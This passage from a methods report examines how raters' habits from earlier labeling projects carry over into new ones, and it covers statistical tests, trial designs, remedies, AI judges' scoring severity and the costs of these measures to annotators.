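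The test can't detect carryover that affects all topics similarly. A month on project A might make a rater favor direct answers on every topic, including home repairs. The gap would then be similar on both kinds of item, and the subtraction would remove it along with the rater's natural taste. To find such a shift, the analyst would need labels the same raters gave before they joined project A.

### Other explanations for the gap

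The most serious problem is that raters aren't assigned to projects at random. A vendor might recruit nurses for project A because it was about medicines, and nurses may be more comfortable than most people with an answer that names a dose. They would choose more direct answers about medicines, but not about home repairs, so the test would show a gap even if working on project A hadn't changed how they rate. This gap probably wouldn't fade, which is one reason to look at several weeks.

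Abrupt cancellations could help detect carryover. When a vendor cancels project A after a few days, as happened to the Mercor worker Katya on her project, it leaves raters who passed the same selection as the project's other raters but hardly practiced its rules. If nurses who spent two months on a similar project lean toward direct answers and nurses whose project ended after two days don't, their profession can't explain the difference.

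The gap can also shrink because raters leave, even if no individual rater changes. If project B dismisses raters who make many mistakes, those with the strongest old habits will be the first to go. The analyst should therefore follow the same people from week to week, rather than compare everyone present in the first week with everyone present in the fourth.

The items may also change during a project. If most raters from project A joined project B in October, when it happened to receive milder questions about medicines, they had good reason to choose more direct answers. Comparing raters who labeled the same items in the same week solves this problem. Anchor items, which have known labels and are repeated throughout the project, solve it even when the groups never work at the same time.

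General experience is easier to control for. Someone who has worked on several projects may read guidelines faster and make fewer mistakes than a beginner, so the comparison group should be people who spent about as long on another project whose rules don't conflict with B's.

AI tools are harder to rule out. If many raters on project A pasted their tasks into a chatbot that picks direct answers about medicines, and kept doing so on project B, they would make the same errors that the test is meant to detect. A vendor could give the conflict items to popular chatbots and check whether the gap appears only on items where a chatbot picks the direct answer. It could also look for labels submitted too quickly for anyone to have read both answers. There is no particular reason to expect errors from a chatbot to fade as raters gain practice, but they might change suddenly when the chatbot's developer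 releases a new version.

### Separating raters from what they rate

A company that reviews job interviews conducted by an AI agent could easily have missed a large improvement because its reviewers changed. Zhang and Esposito (2026), in *Reliability of AI Agents*, analyzed 2,611 recordings from the recruitment firm micro1, which the reviewers scored in 14 batches between March and August 2026. The batch a recording came from explained only 1.4 percent of the variation in scores. Adding the reviewer's identity raised the figure to 16.2 percent.

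One reviewer worked alone until late May, when a second joined and scored recordings from the same batches 0.79 standard deviations lower. As a result, the average score hardly changed over the months, but after adjustment for the reviewers it rose by about 0.1 standard deviations a month. Zhang and Esposito could make this adjustment only because the two reviewers had worked on nine batches at the same time. If the second had replaced the first, there would have been no way to tell whether lower scores came from a stricter reviewer or a worse agent.

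A vendor would have the same problem if all the raters from project A labeled one set of items and everyone else labeled another, so it should have raters with different histories label the same items.

The study also shows that a reviewer's strictness can vary by item, so one number isn't enough to describe it. The second reviewer was 1.40 standard deviations stricter about delays in the conversation but only 0.13 stricter about its structure, and was less likely to report a critical failure. Correcting each rater's labels for average severity could leave most of the carryover in place, because carryover would affect some items much more than others. Zhang and Esposito didn't examine what the reviewers had done before. They also had only three reviewers, so the 16.2 percent can't be treated as typical of labeling projects.

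Several statistical models can separate the sources of labeling error. In *From Ground Truth to Measurement*, Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026) divide errors into parts that come from the item, the rater and the situation, such as tiredness or a noisy room. They applied the model to 500 items for which four people had judged whether one sentence follows from another. On the log-odds scale, the standard deviations were 0.74 for items, 0.30 for raters and 0.22 for situations. An item one standard deviation harder than average about doubled the odds of an error, while a rater one standard deviation more error-prone than average raised them by about 35 percent. The figure for raters is rough because there were only four.

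This model has no separate place for carryover. A lasting habit would look like part of the rater, and one that faded within days would look like part of the situation. An analyst who knows the work histories could add a term:

log-odds of an error = item + rater + situation + h × (rater worked on project A) × (conflict item)

Each bracket is 1 if the statement inside it is true and 0 if it is false, so h only affects raters from project A on conflict items. h is the same difference in differences as before, but this form can handle raters who labeled different numbers of items. Errors have to be defined as departures from the client's rules. Chew and colleagues measured errors mainly against the raters' consensus, which would itself be wrong if most of the team had the same old habit.

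In a second round two months later, the same four people judged whether one another's labels and explanations made sense. Chew and colleagues use such judgments to find out whether certain pairs approve of each other's labels unusually often. A vendor could similarly check whether raters from the same earlier project approve of each other's labels more often than other pairs do, particularly on conflict items.

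Testing researchers have long used a related family, many-facet Rasch models, to correct exam scores for strict and lenient examiners. Sachdeva and Boudol (2026), in *Rating the Raters*, apply one to hate speech, where raters answer several questions about each comment on scales such as "agree" to "strongly agree". The model predicts the log-odds of choosing one answer over the next milder one:

log-odds = comment - question - rater - step

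The first term is how hateful the comment is. The second is higher for questions that only extreme comments satisfy, such as whether a comment calls for genocide, and the last is the extra difficulty of moving up to that answer. The rater term measures how much it takes for this person to call something hateful. Sachdeva and Boudol call this severity, but a rater with a high value is less likely to call a comment hateful. Suppose a comment scores 1, the question 0.5 and the step 0. A rater at 0.2 has log-odds of 0.3 and picks the harsher of the two answers 57 percent of the time, while a rater at 0.8 picks it 43 percent of the time.

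Sachdeva and Boudol first fitted the scale to human ratings. They then held the scores of the comments and questions fixed and placed language models on the scale as new raters. A vendor could do the same with anchor items by fixing the items' scores using expert labels, then estimating a rater's position on the scale before project A, just after it, and a few weeks into project B.

For this, the rater term has to change over time. With invented numbers, it might follow

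rater term in week t = usual value + 0.4 × 0.5^t

so that a leftover leniency of 0.4 at the start falls to 0.2 after one week and 0.1 after two. Mignemi, Martinková and Paganin (2026), in *Dynamic Extended Generalized Many-Facet Rasch Model*, cite earlier work on drifting severity and model two other changes. In their version, a rating can depend on whatever the rater judged just before, and raters can become better or worse at telling similar cases apart as they go along. Including these effects would help an analyst avoid mistaking the influence of the previous item, or plain fatigue, for a habit from an earlier project.

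All of these models work best when software assigns items at random. If raters choose their own tasks, as OpenAI's contractors partly do, someone who marks many answers unsafe may have picked the worst ones. *The anchoring method* offers a partial solution to the same problem among interviewers. An interviewer who works day shifts, for example, may reach more retired people and so record worse health. The method uses a second variable, the anchor, which is related to health but which interviewers can't affect, such as age. It then fits both variables together:

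age = average age + respondent's deviation

health = average health + interviewer + respondent's deviation

Only the second equation has a term for the interviewer. The deviations in age and health are correlated, so if one interviewer's respondents are older than average, the model predicts that they will be less healthy and attributes only the remaining difference to the interviewer.

For labels, the anchor could be a harm grade an expert gave each answer beforehand. Suppose a rater marks 40 percent of answers unsafe and the team average is 30 percent, but the expert grades suggest that an average rater would have marked 38 percent of this rater's answers unsafe. Then only 2 of the 10 points between the rater and the team average are due to the rater.

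The anchor has to be free of rater influence and closely related to the label, and good anchors are hard to find. According to the article's discussion, the method is also no replacement for random assignment. It accounts only for which items a rater received, so it can't correct for nurses being more likely to join project A.

### When everyone applies the wrong rule

Clients usually check quality by measuring how often raters agree, or by showing a rater the same item twice. Neither check would detect a team that consistently applies the previous client's rules.

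Suppose 50 raters move together from a project that counted naming any dose as harmful to a new client's project, where an answer is harmful only if it helps someone hurt another person. If all 50 keep using the old rule, they will agree with one another and give the same labels again a week later, so the client will see excellent quality scores. But the dataset will label every answer that mentions a dose as harmful, and taking a majority vote won't correct this.

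Ghafouri and colleagues describe the same problem for individual raters. One person may take "helpful" to mean informative, while another takes it to mean emotionally supportive. Someone who always uses the first meaning will look very reliable even if the client had the second in mind. Ghafouri and colleagues don't discuss earlier projects, but a definition carried over from an old client would have the same effect.

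Repeat ratings reveal problems other than carryover. Ghafouri and colleagues examined 44 cases in PRISM in which someone rated the identical reply more than once and the scores differed by at least 15 points on a 100-point scale. They concluded that in 57 percent of these cases the person had no real preference. For example, one rater gave the same friendly greeting 10, 50 and 100 points. In another 32 percent, the person seemed to have made up a preference on the spot. When asked whether Kanye West is a good role model, the model gave a neutral reply that one person scored 87 and then 54, perhaps because it looked balanced the first time and evasive the second.

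PluriHarms compared the same person's harm ratings for prompts that meant the same thing in different words. The ratings differed by more than 30 points in 16.7 percent of 281 comparisons. This comparison measures inconsistency, so it could miss carryover from an old rule, which may be very stable.

Removing inconsistent raters could make carryover worse. The raters who have practiced the old rule most may be the most consistent, while someone still learning the new rule may label the same item differently on different days. When Ghafouri and colleagues removed the least consistent raters from PluriHarms, the majority verdict on whether a prompt was harmful flipped for 18.6 percent of prompts. The more consistent half had rated prompts about 13 points more harmful on average, so the filter also made the standard stricter.

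High agreement can also hide a badly designed scale. Sachdeva and Boudol found that nine language models agreed well on whether comments called for violence (Krippendorff's alpha was 0.758, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). But the steps on the answer scale were out of order, so a higher answer didn't reliably mean a more violent comment.

A client needs a standard from outside the team to catch a misreading that the whole team shares. Experts who know the new guidelines and never worked on the old project could label a set of conflict items, and the client could check how often the raters' labels match theirs. Ghafouri and colleagues also suggest interviewing raters about how they understand the criteria, and looking for items that groups of raters treat differently. The conflict-item test is a comparison of this second kind, so it fails if the whole team came from the same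 project and there is no other group to compare.

### A randomized trial

A trial avoids systematic differences between the raters who join each project, because the researcher assigns them at random. Half the raters would work on project A and half on a neutral task of the same length and pay. The neutral task should use similar texts, so that both groups are equally tired and equally familiar with the topic. For example, raters could mark spelling mistakes in answers about medicines. Everyone would then read project B's guidelines, take a short quiz on them, and label the same 100 conflict items, with the order randomized for each rater.

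The result is the difference between the groups in how often they choose the answer that project A favors. Agreement items aren't strictly necessary, since random assignment balances tastes on average, but they would show whether the habit spreads to other topics. The quiz can show whether raters who make mistakes had misunderstood the new rule or knew it and followed the old one anyway. The researcher shouldn't exclude people who fail the quiz, because project A may have caused them to fail.

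The number of raters per group follows from a standard formula:

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × (s² + p(1 - p)/m) / d²

Here d is the difference to detect, s is the standard deviation between raters, p is the typical rate of choosing the answer, and m is the number of items per rater. The 1.96 sets the risk of a false alarm at 5 percent, and the 0.84 gives the trial an 80 percent chance of detecting a real difference of size d (its power). With a difference of 3 points, a standard deviation of 5 points, a rate of 40 percent and 100 items,

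n = 15.68 × (0.0025 + 0.0024) / 0.0009 = 86 after rounding up

so the trial needs 172 people. The table shows how the number changes with other assumptions.

| Difference to detect | Items per rater | Standard deviation between raters | Raters per group |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 points | 100 | 5 points | 86 |
| 3 points | 1,000 | 5 points | 48 |
| 3 points | 100 | 10 points | 217 |
| 5 points | 100 | 5 points | 31 |
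| 1 point | 100 | 5 points | about 770 |

Having each person label ten times as many items cuts the number of people needed by less than half, for the same reason that a small team can't make up for its size by labeling more. That number depends heavily on the assumed 5-point spread between raters, which is a guess. A pilot with 30 or 40 people would roughly estimate the true spread.

The trial wouldn't be very expensive. If each person worked 20 hours at $15 an hour, the median in the union's survey, wages would come to about $52,000. Lambert puts the price of a smaller contract for preference data at about $500,000.

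If the estimated carryover were zero, the researcher could still rule out an effect much larger than the margin of error, which would be about 2.1 points. But that would only apply to the amount of practice in the trial, because six months on project A might leave a habit that two days would not.

A third group could first practice guidelines more cautious than B's. If both groups that practiced other guidelines first shift toward those guidelines, and so in opposite directions, fatigue or boredom can't explain the shifts. The researcher could also have some people start project B the next morning and others a week later, to see how quickly the effect fades. Detecting a 3-point difference in carryover between the two delays requires about four times as many raters as detecting 3 points of carryover. The same trial could include safety labels, if enough answers fall between the two projects'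 thresholds.

### Why not let everyone do both projects?

Every rater could instead work on both projects, half doing A first and half doing B first. Medical researchers call this design a crossover trial. It may be more efficient because each patient takes both drugs, so differences between patients cancel out when researchers compare the drugs. But the first drug may still be active when the patient takes the second.

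The usual test for this adds up each patient's results from both periods and compares the totals of the two groups. For raters, the totals would be

A then B: result on A + result on B + leftover from A

B then A: result on B + result on A + leftover from B

If neither project leaves anything behind, the groups' average totals should be the same. But each total includes the rater's personal leniency twice, which doubles the differences between raters that the crossover was supposed to remove. Under the same assumptions as before, the standard deviation of a total is about 12 points, compared with 7 points for a single result in the simpler trial. If only project A leaves a habit, and that habit shifts results by 3 points, the test needs about 260 raters per group instead of 86. With 86, it would miss the effect nearly two-thirds of the time.

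Equal carryover effects can also cancel out. If the researcher counts errors under the current guidelines, and each project adds 3 points of errors to the next, both totals rise by 3 and the test detects no carryover. Counting direct answers works better when one habit raises the count and the other lowers it, because the totals then differ by 6 points, but a researcher can't know in advance that the habits will be equally strong.

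Medical statisticians came to distrust this test. In *The Two-Period Change-over Design and Its Use in Clinical Trials* (1965), Grizzle recommended testing for carryover first, with a lenient 10 percent threshold to make up for the test's low power. If the test found carryover, researchers were to discard the second period and compare the drugs using only the first. Freeman (1989) showed that this two-step procedure produces false positives more often than the nominal 5 percent. If one group happens to contain healthier patients, its totals will be higher, which looks like carryover. The researchers then use only the first period, where the same healthier patients make one drug look better.

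Senn, in the textbook *Cross-over Trials in Clinical Research*, advises researchers not to base the analysis on such a test, and instead to use what they know about the drugs to leave enough time between treatments for the first one to wear off. Nobody knows how long an old guideline keeps affecting annotators, and a trial would have to find that out. The simpler design, in which everyone labels project B's items but only one group has practiced project A, is therefore better for measuring carryover.

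## Ways to design projects against carryover

Nobody appears to have tested a remedy against carryover itself, so the case for each one rests on related experiments and arithmetic. The most cost-effective remedy is probably to have raters practice on conflict items before they start and to keep checking their labels on such items during the project. Warning raters to ignore earlier projects would cost less, but people who try to ignore an influence often overcorrect.

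### Who labels which items

A vendor can prevent carryover between two of its own projects by giving them separate teams. Someone who never works under the conflicting guidelines can't bring along their rules, standards or habits. (The same person may still learn conflicting rules on another platform.)

The drawback of splitting raters between projects is that each rater has more influence on the labels. Suppose two projects need 100,000 safety labels each. If the vendor splits the team instead of having everyone work on both, each project gets twice as many labels per person from half as many people. The table is calculated with the design-effect formula, using a ρ of 0.01 and a rate of 30 percent of answers marked unsafe. The last column shows how far carryover would have to shift the average before splitting the team reduces the total error.

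| Raters in total | Typical error if all work on both, without carryover | Typical error with separate teams | Shift that justifies splitting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.5 points | 2.1 points | 1.4 points |
| 40 | 0.7 points | 1.0 points | 0.7 points |
| 100 | 0.5 points | 0.7 points | 0.5 points |
| 1,000 | 0.2 points | 0.3 points | 0.1 points |

A large vendor should therefore split its raters even if carryover is slight, while a team of 10 should accept a shift of 1 point. Raters differ more on conflict items, so splitting is worthwhile there only if the shift is larger. With a ρ of 0.1, a team of 100 should split only if the shift exceeds about 1.4 points, though the shift is probably also larger on those items.

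The vendor could instead keep raters off only the items where the two projects' guidelines conflict. Raters from a project that favored direct answers about medicines would label everything except questions about medicines. This keeps most of the work open to everyone, but someone has to sort the items first, and this approach isn't possible where raters write their own prompts.

If a vendor can't keep annotators from lenient and strict projects apart, it can put equal numbers of each in every batch. Their errors cancel in the average only if the two groups' old habits are equally strong. If one group's rate of "unsafe" labels is 5 points too low and the other's is 3 points too high, the rate for an equal mix is still 1 point too low. For important items, the vendor could ask one rater from each background and send any disagreement to an expert, which at least doubles the cost of those labels.

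### Telling raters what has changed

A client might ask annotators not to let earlier projects influence them. A 1994 review quoted in Econlib's *Overcoming Bias* (2010) found that such warnings sometimes removed the bias, sometimes removed only part of it, sometimes made people overcorrect, and sometimes did nothing.

Petty, Wegener and White (1998), in *Flexible Correction Processes in Social Judgment*, had students at Ohio State University read a proposal for compulsory final exams from a speaker who had either praised the students or called them immature. Students with little reason or capacity to think about the proposal liked it more when it came from the friendly speaker, while those who read it carefully rated it about the same either way. The researchers told other students not to let their feelings about the speaker influence them. Among careful readers, this instruction made the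 rude speaker more persuasive than the friendly one, because they corrected for a bias that careful readers didn't seem to have.

This experiment had only 56 students in eight groups. Halfway through it, Ohio State lost a football game to the University of Michigan, where the speaker had once worked. Petty and colleagues separately analyzed the students they tested after the game and found that the instruction had no effect on them, perhaps because they felt their dislike was justified. A rater who believes that people deserve straight answers about medicines might ignore a warning for the same reason.

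*Overcorrection* describes an experiment in which people compared two job candidates who each had two positive letters. One also had a negative letter, which later turned out to be irrelevant. People rated that candidate higher, although the valid information about both was the same. Similarly, a rater who learns that an old rule against naming doses no longer applies might rate answers that name doses too highly.

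Even reminding annotators of an earlier task may be enough to counter carryover from it. In *Awareness of the influence as a determinant of assimilation versus contrast*, Strack, Schwarz and colleagues (1993) had 83 students write down words during a task about musical tones. Some of the words suggested either helpfulness or dishonesty. The students then read about Thomas, who gets exam questions for a friend. They rated his likability at 6.10 out of 9 after the helpful words and 4.95 after the dishonest ones. When the researchers first asked them about the tone task, the order reversed, with ratings of 5.60 after the helpful words and 6.95 after the dishonest ones.

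This last result needs caution because the groups had only about 20 people each and the method resembles the hostile-sentence experiment that failed to replicate. McCarthy and Gervais later tried to create favorable conditions for that effect, still didn't detect it, and advised researchers to stop looking for it with such methods. The evidence from Petty and colleagues is more relevant to guidelines because it doesn't depend on hidden cues.

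Describing the new rule precisely can reduce the risk of overcorrection, because raters don't have to guess how far to adjust. For example, the guidelines could say, "Some projects treat any dose as unsafe. In this project, an answer may give the dose printed on the package." This wording also avoids naming another client.

Raters should then practice on about 20 items where the two projects' rules conflict, and see the correct labels. Practice addresses both remembered rules and learned habits, and it worked better than verbal repetition in the sorting experiments by Pfeuffer and colleagues. The set should also include some items where the projects agree, such as a question about giving adult tablets to a baby, to identify raters who have overcorrected and pick the direct answer even there.

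Half an hour of paid practice for 50 raters costs $375 at $15 an hour, plus an expert's time to prepare the items. But raters might pass the test and return to old habits when they have to hurry. Constant feedback can also make people too reluctant to report rare problems, as it did in the experiment with blue dots. The practice set should therefore contain about the same proportion of unsafe answers as the real work.

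### Asking about one rule at a time

When raters choose the better answer overall, they have to decide how much each quality matters, and they may weigh those qualities the way a previous client wanted. The new client can avoid this by asking separately which answer is more helpful and which is more cautious, then combining the results itself.

In the earlier painkiller example, the direct answer's advantage would then be the correct -0.4, whatever weights the rater applied before. This doesn't help if an earlier project changed what the rater considers cautious.

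In 2022, DeepMind had raters check an experimental chatbot called Sparrow against one rule at a time, but it didn't test whether this reduced carryover. *LLM Judges as Raters* (Sunkavalli, 2026) tested a similar separation with six AI models that graded essays. When an AI model scored five aspects of an essay in one request, the five scores were more alike than the paper's statistical model of essay quality could explain. Using a separate request for each aspect roughly halved this excess similarity, from a median correlation of 0.31 to 0.16. People may benefit less from separate questions, because they remember their previous answer even when the next question is on a new screen.

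Five questions also take longer than one, and a list of rules can miss what makes an answer good. A client who wants raters' own opinions about overall quality won't get them from fixed weights. It makes most sense to split the question only on topics where guidelines often conflict.

The relevant rule should stay on the screen with an example, since people often skip instructions. No experiment seems to have tested whether this reduces carryover, and the evidence on instructions in general is thin. In *Confusing the Crowd*, Wu and Quinn (2017) tested eight versions of the instructions for one small online task, with 15 workers per version. The basic version followed none of the usual advice on writing instructions, and each of the others followed one piece of it. Compared with the basic version, accuracy was 30 percentage points higher when the instructions named the tool to use and 20 points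 higher when they gave examples, but neither difference reached the 32 points needed for statistical significance.

Both versions helped with a specific mistake many workers made, forgetting to shorten a web address. An example of the exact decision raters tend to get wrong may likewise help more than a general definition of "harmful". Length can also be a problem. The version that explained why work might be rejected had 199 words, about twice as many as the others, and the share of workers who took the task after seeing it was 45 percentage points lower than with the basic version.

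### Breaks and warm-up items

No study seems to show how long a break must be for a practiced labeling rule to fade. A week may be too short, since the links between items and answers in the sorting experiments lasted at least that long. A week's break would also cost fifty raters a total of $21,750 if each lost 29 hours of work at $15 an hour.

A cheaper option is for the client to start each rater on warm-up items and discard those labels. In the labeling experiments, the influence of recent items took from a few items to more than 28 to fade. Discarding each rater's first 30 labels would lose 1.5 percent of a 2,000-label assignment and might remove much of that influence. The influence of a rule that a rater has applied for a month could take far longer to fade.

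The kind of activity people do between two tasks seems to matter more than the amount. *Buffer Items* (Schwarz and Hippler, 1992) describes experiments in which researchers first asked Americans what their representative in Congress had done for their district. Most people knew little, and they then said they followed politics less closely. The effect stayed virtually the same after 101 unrelated questions, which took up to 17 minutes.

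A single relevant question worked much better. In a survey of 597 people, 21 percent said they followed politics only now and then or hardly at all. This rose to 39.4 percent after the question about the representative, but only to 29.6 percent when people were also asked how good the representative's public relations work was, which gave them another explanation for knowing so little. *Question-Order Effects in Surveys* reports a similar benefit from a question that offered an excuse.

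Placing unrelated questions between two related ones can reverse a carryover effect. In one experiment, American students said whether a parent-teacher association or the Ku Klux Klan should be allowed to speak in public, then answered a question about free speech in general. Students asked about the parent-teacher association supported free speech less than the others when the general question came next, but more when eight other questions came in between. Schwarz and Hippler suggest that, with the questions separated, students no longer noticed the connection and so stopped excluding the organization from their general judgment. In a German experiment on free speech, six unrelated questions produced an effect in the same direction, and 31 questions over five pages removed it.

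A short break could therefore make carryover worse if raters stop noticing that a judgment comes from the old project. This is speculative because the survey effects occurred within minutes. Still, the possibility is a good reason to have raters practice the new rule on warm-up items, and to keep discarding their labels until they agree with experts on conflict items.

### Correcting the labels afterward

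Anchor items with expert labels can reveal a shift from any of the mechanisms, and clients can use them to correct it. The anchors should include conflict items, because a habit that affects only medicines would not show up on ordinary ones. One rater's 100 anchor labels are too few to measure a 3-point shift, because their standard error is about 5 points. For a group of 25 raters with the same history, the standard error is about 1.4 points, so it is better to correct groups than individuals. Raters may recognize repeated items and learn their answers, so clients have to replace the items from time to time.

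A client who knows raters' histories can include them when fitting the reward model:

P(y1 preferred to y2) = 1/(1 + exp(-(r1 - r2 + h × t)))

Here t is 1 if the rater came from a project that favored y1, -1 if that project favored y2, and 0 otherwise, and h is the strength of the old habit. Suppose the correct gap for the direct painkiller answer is -0.4 and h is 0.3. Raters from a project that favored direct answers choose it 48 percent of the time, and raters with t = 0 choose it 40 percent of the time. Once the model has learned both numbers, the client drops h and trains the language model on the gap of -0.4.

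No published reward model seems to use this correction. Like the conflict-item test, it fails if all the annotators came from the same project and can misclassify real expertise, such as nurses' medical knowledge, as an old habit.

Clients should also store the guideline version with every label, which takes almost no effort. This lets them find and relabel items that a new rule affects, though it doesn't change how raters judge. It works only if the client records when each rater received the new version, not just when the client published it.

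Adjusting the average can leave many individual labels wrong. Sunkavalli tested this on AI judges of Brazilian practice exam essays, with a pass mark of 600 out of 1,000. Before correction, 56 percent of all essays had passing human scores but failing scores from Amazon's Nova Lite model. After an adjustment based on 100 human-scored essays, this fell to 10 percent, but the model now wrongly passed another 16 percent. The adjustment removed most of the model's excess strictness but did not make it good at identifying which essays deserved to pass.

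### Using AI judges instead

An AI model has no memory of earlier, separate requests, so its work for one client can't carry over into its labels for another unless the two projects share a conversation or stored memory. The model may still have learned leanings from earlier clients' labels during training.

AI judges also differ in how harshly they score. In August 2026, Sunkavalli published an audit in which 12 models from four providers scored 2,377 essays in Portuguese and English. On the Brazilian exams, the models' average scores ranged from 30 points above the human scores to 189 points below them. Their correlations with human scores were all between 0.47 and 0.56, so a client who checked only the correlations would have missed the 219-point difference. On the English essays, the models' average scores differed by 15 to 33 percent of the scale, compared with about 1 percent between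 two trained people.

Severity changed between versions in all five pairs. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was 133 points stricter than Sonnet 4.5, while Amazon's Nova 2 Lite was 125 points more lenient than Nova Lite. If a client updates a judge mid-project, the shift could therefore be much larger than the 3-point changes in the carryover examples, although points on an essay scale and percentages of labels aren't directly comparable.

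The results didn't support all of Sunkavalli's predictions. Adjusting for severity didn't change the ranking of the models by more than chance would explain, although the test could have missed small changes. Sunkavalli had also expected that a new version might change in severity while agreeing with people as well as before, but agreement changed clearly in four of the five comparisons. Repeated scoring made the results more stable but not more accurate. Even the best model was less accurate than a second trained person on three of the four sets of English essays.

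Regular checks are cheap, as the whole audit cost about $460 in model use. Scoring the same 20 essays with both versions would detect four of the five changes at least 86 percent of the time, but detecting the smallest change, 19 points, would take about 100 essays. Severity also depended on the scoring instructions, so a correction from one project may not work on the next.

AI judges can follow guidelines written for human annotators. In *Refining and Reusing Annotation Guidelines for LLM Annotation*, Kim, Kim and Aizawa (2026) had GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and a DeepSeek model mark terms such as diseases in medical abstracts. They scored the models by F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and combines the share of marked terms that are correct with the share of correct terms that the model finds. The full guidelines raised GPT-5's F1 from 0.46 to 0.73 on one dataset and raised the three models' F1 by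 0.05 to 0.08 on another.

Kim and colleagues then had the models revise the guidelines after checking their mistakes on 10 documents. This typically raised scores by only 0.01 to 0.03, and some new rules caused new errors, so most of the benefit came from including the existing guidelines. Newer models may follow guidelines better, but marking disease names depends less on values than choosing between two answers about painkillers does. An AI judge is probably most useful as a second opinion on conflict items, with its own anchor items and a fixed version.

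### What the remedies cost raters

A complete work history would require vendors to share records about individual annotators. *Big Tech sets unfair terms and conditions for AI data workers globally* (Silva) found that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia together use at least 30 companies for data work. Clients could use a shared register to help correct labels, but they could also use it to turn away anyone who had worked for a rival.

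Clients also have secrets to protect. After Meta announced in 2025 that it would buy 49 percent of Scale AI, Google cut ties with Scale, reportedly to keep Meta from learning Google's strategy and seeing its data. Clients this cautious may not want a vendor to compare their guidelines with a competitor's, even if the analyst sees only codes.

A short test on conflict items avoids much of this problem. It measures a rater's habits directly, including any picked up on another platform, so the vendor doesn't need to ask where they came from. The vendor should use the results to choose training, since a single test is too unreliable for deciding who gets work.

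Separate teams can cost raters income if the vendor forbids them to work elsewhere. If 50 raters each give up 10 hours a week at $15 an hour for a six-week contract, they lose $45,000 in total, or 9 percent of a $500,000 data contract. A client that wants exclusivity should pay the raters at least that much.

Restricting annotators to one client makes them more dependent on that client. Silva reports that a single client can provide 14 to 48 percent of a vendor's revenue. Google accounted for about 30 percent of Appen's revenue when it ended their contract in 2024, and Appen cut at least 100 employees. Nobody knows how many independent contractors lost work, but those with no other client would have lost all their income from labeling.

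Some platforms pay for a task only if the client approves the result, so practice, warm-up items and failed tests could all go unpaid. Raters who expect this would have a reason to rush through the training, so paying for that time also makes the training more likely to work.

### What to adopt first

A reasonable order starts with the cheap steps that also show whether the expensive ones are necessary:

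1. Store the guideline version and coded project history with each label. Every later correction is easier with these records, and the vendor can keep the codes to itself.
2. Add expert-labeled conflict items to the normal work. The evidence that anchor items can detect a shift in severity is good, though much of it comes from essay scoring and AI judges.
3. Pay raters to practice on conflict items, and keep the new rule and an example on the screen. The evidence is indirect, but this should improve the labels even if carryover turns out to be small.
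4. If a shift remains, ask about individual rules on the affected topics, or give those items to raters without the conflicting history.
5. Mix work histories in each batch and adjust for them statistically if the vendor can't reassign the work. Both need better records and more assumptions than the earlier steps.
6. Create fully separate teams only if the measured shift is larger than the loss of precision, and pay raters for any exclusivity.

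Long breaks should wait until a trial shows how quickly old rules fade.
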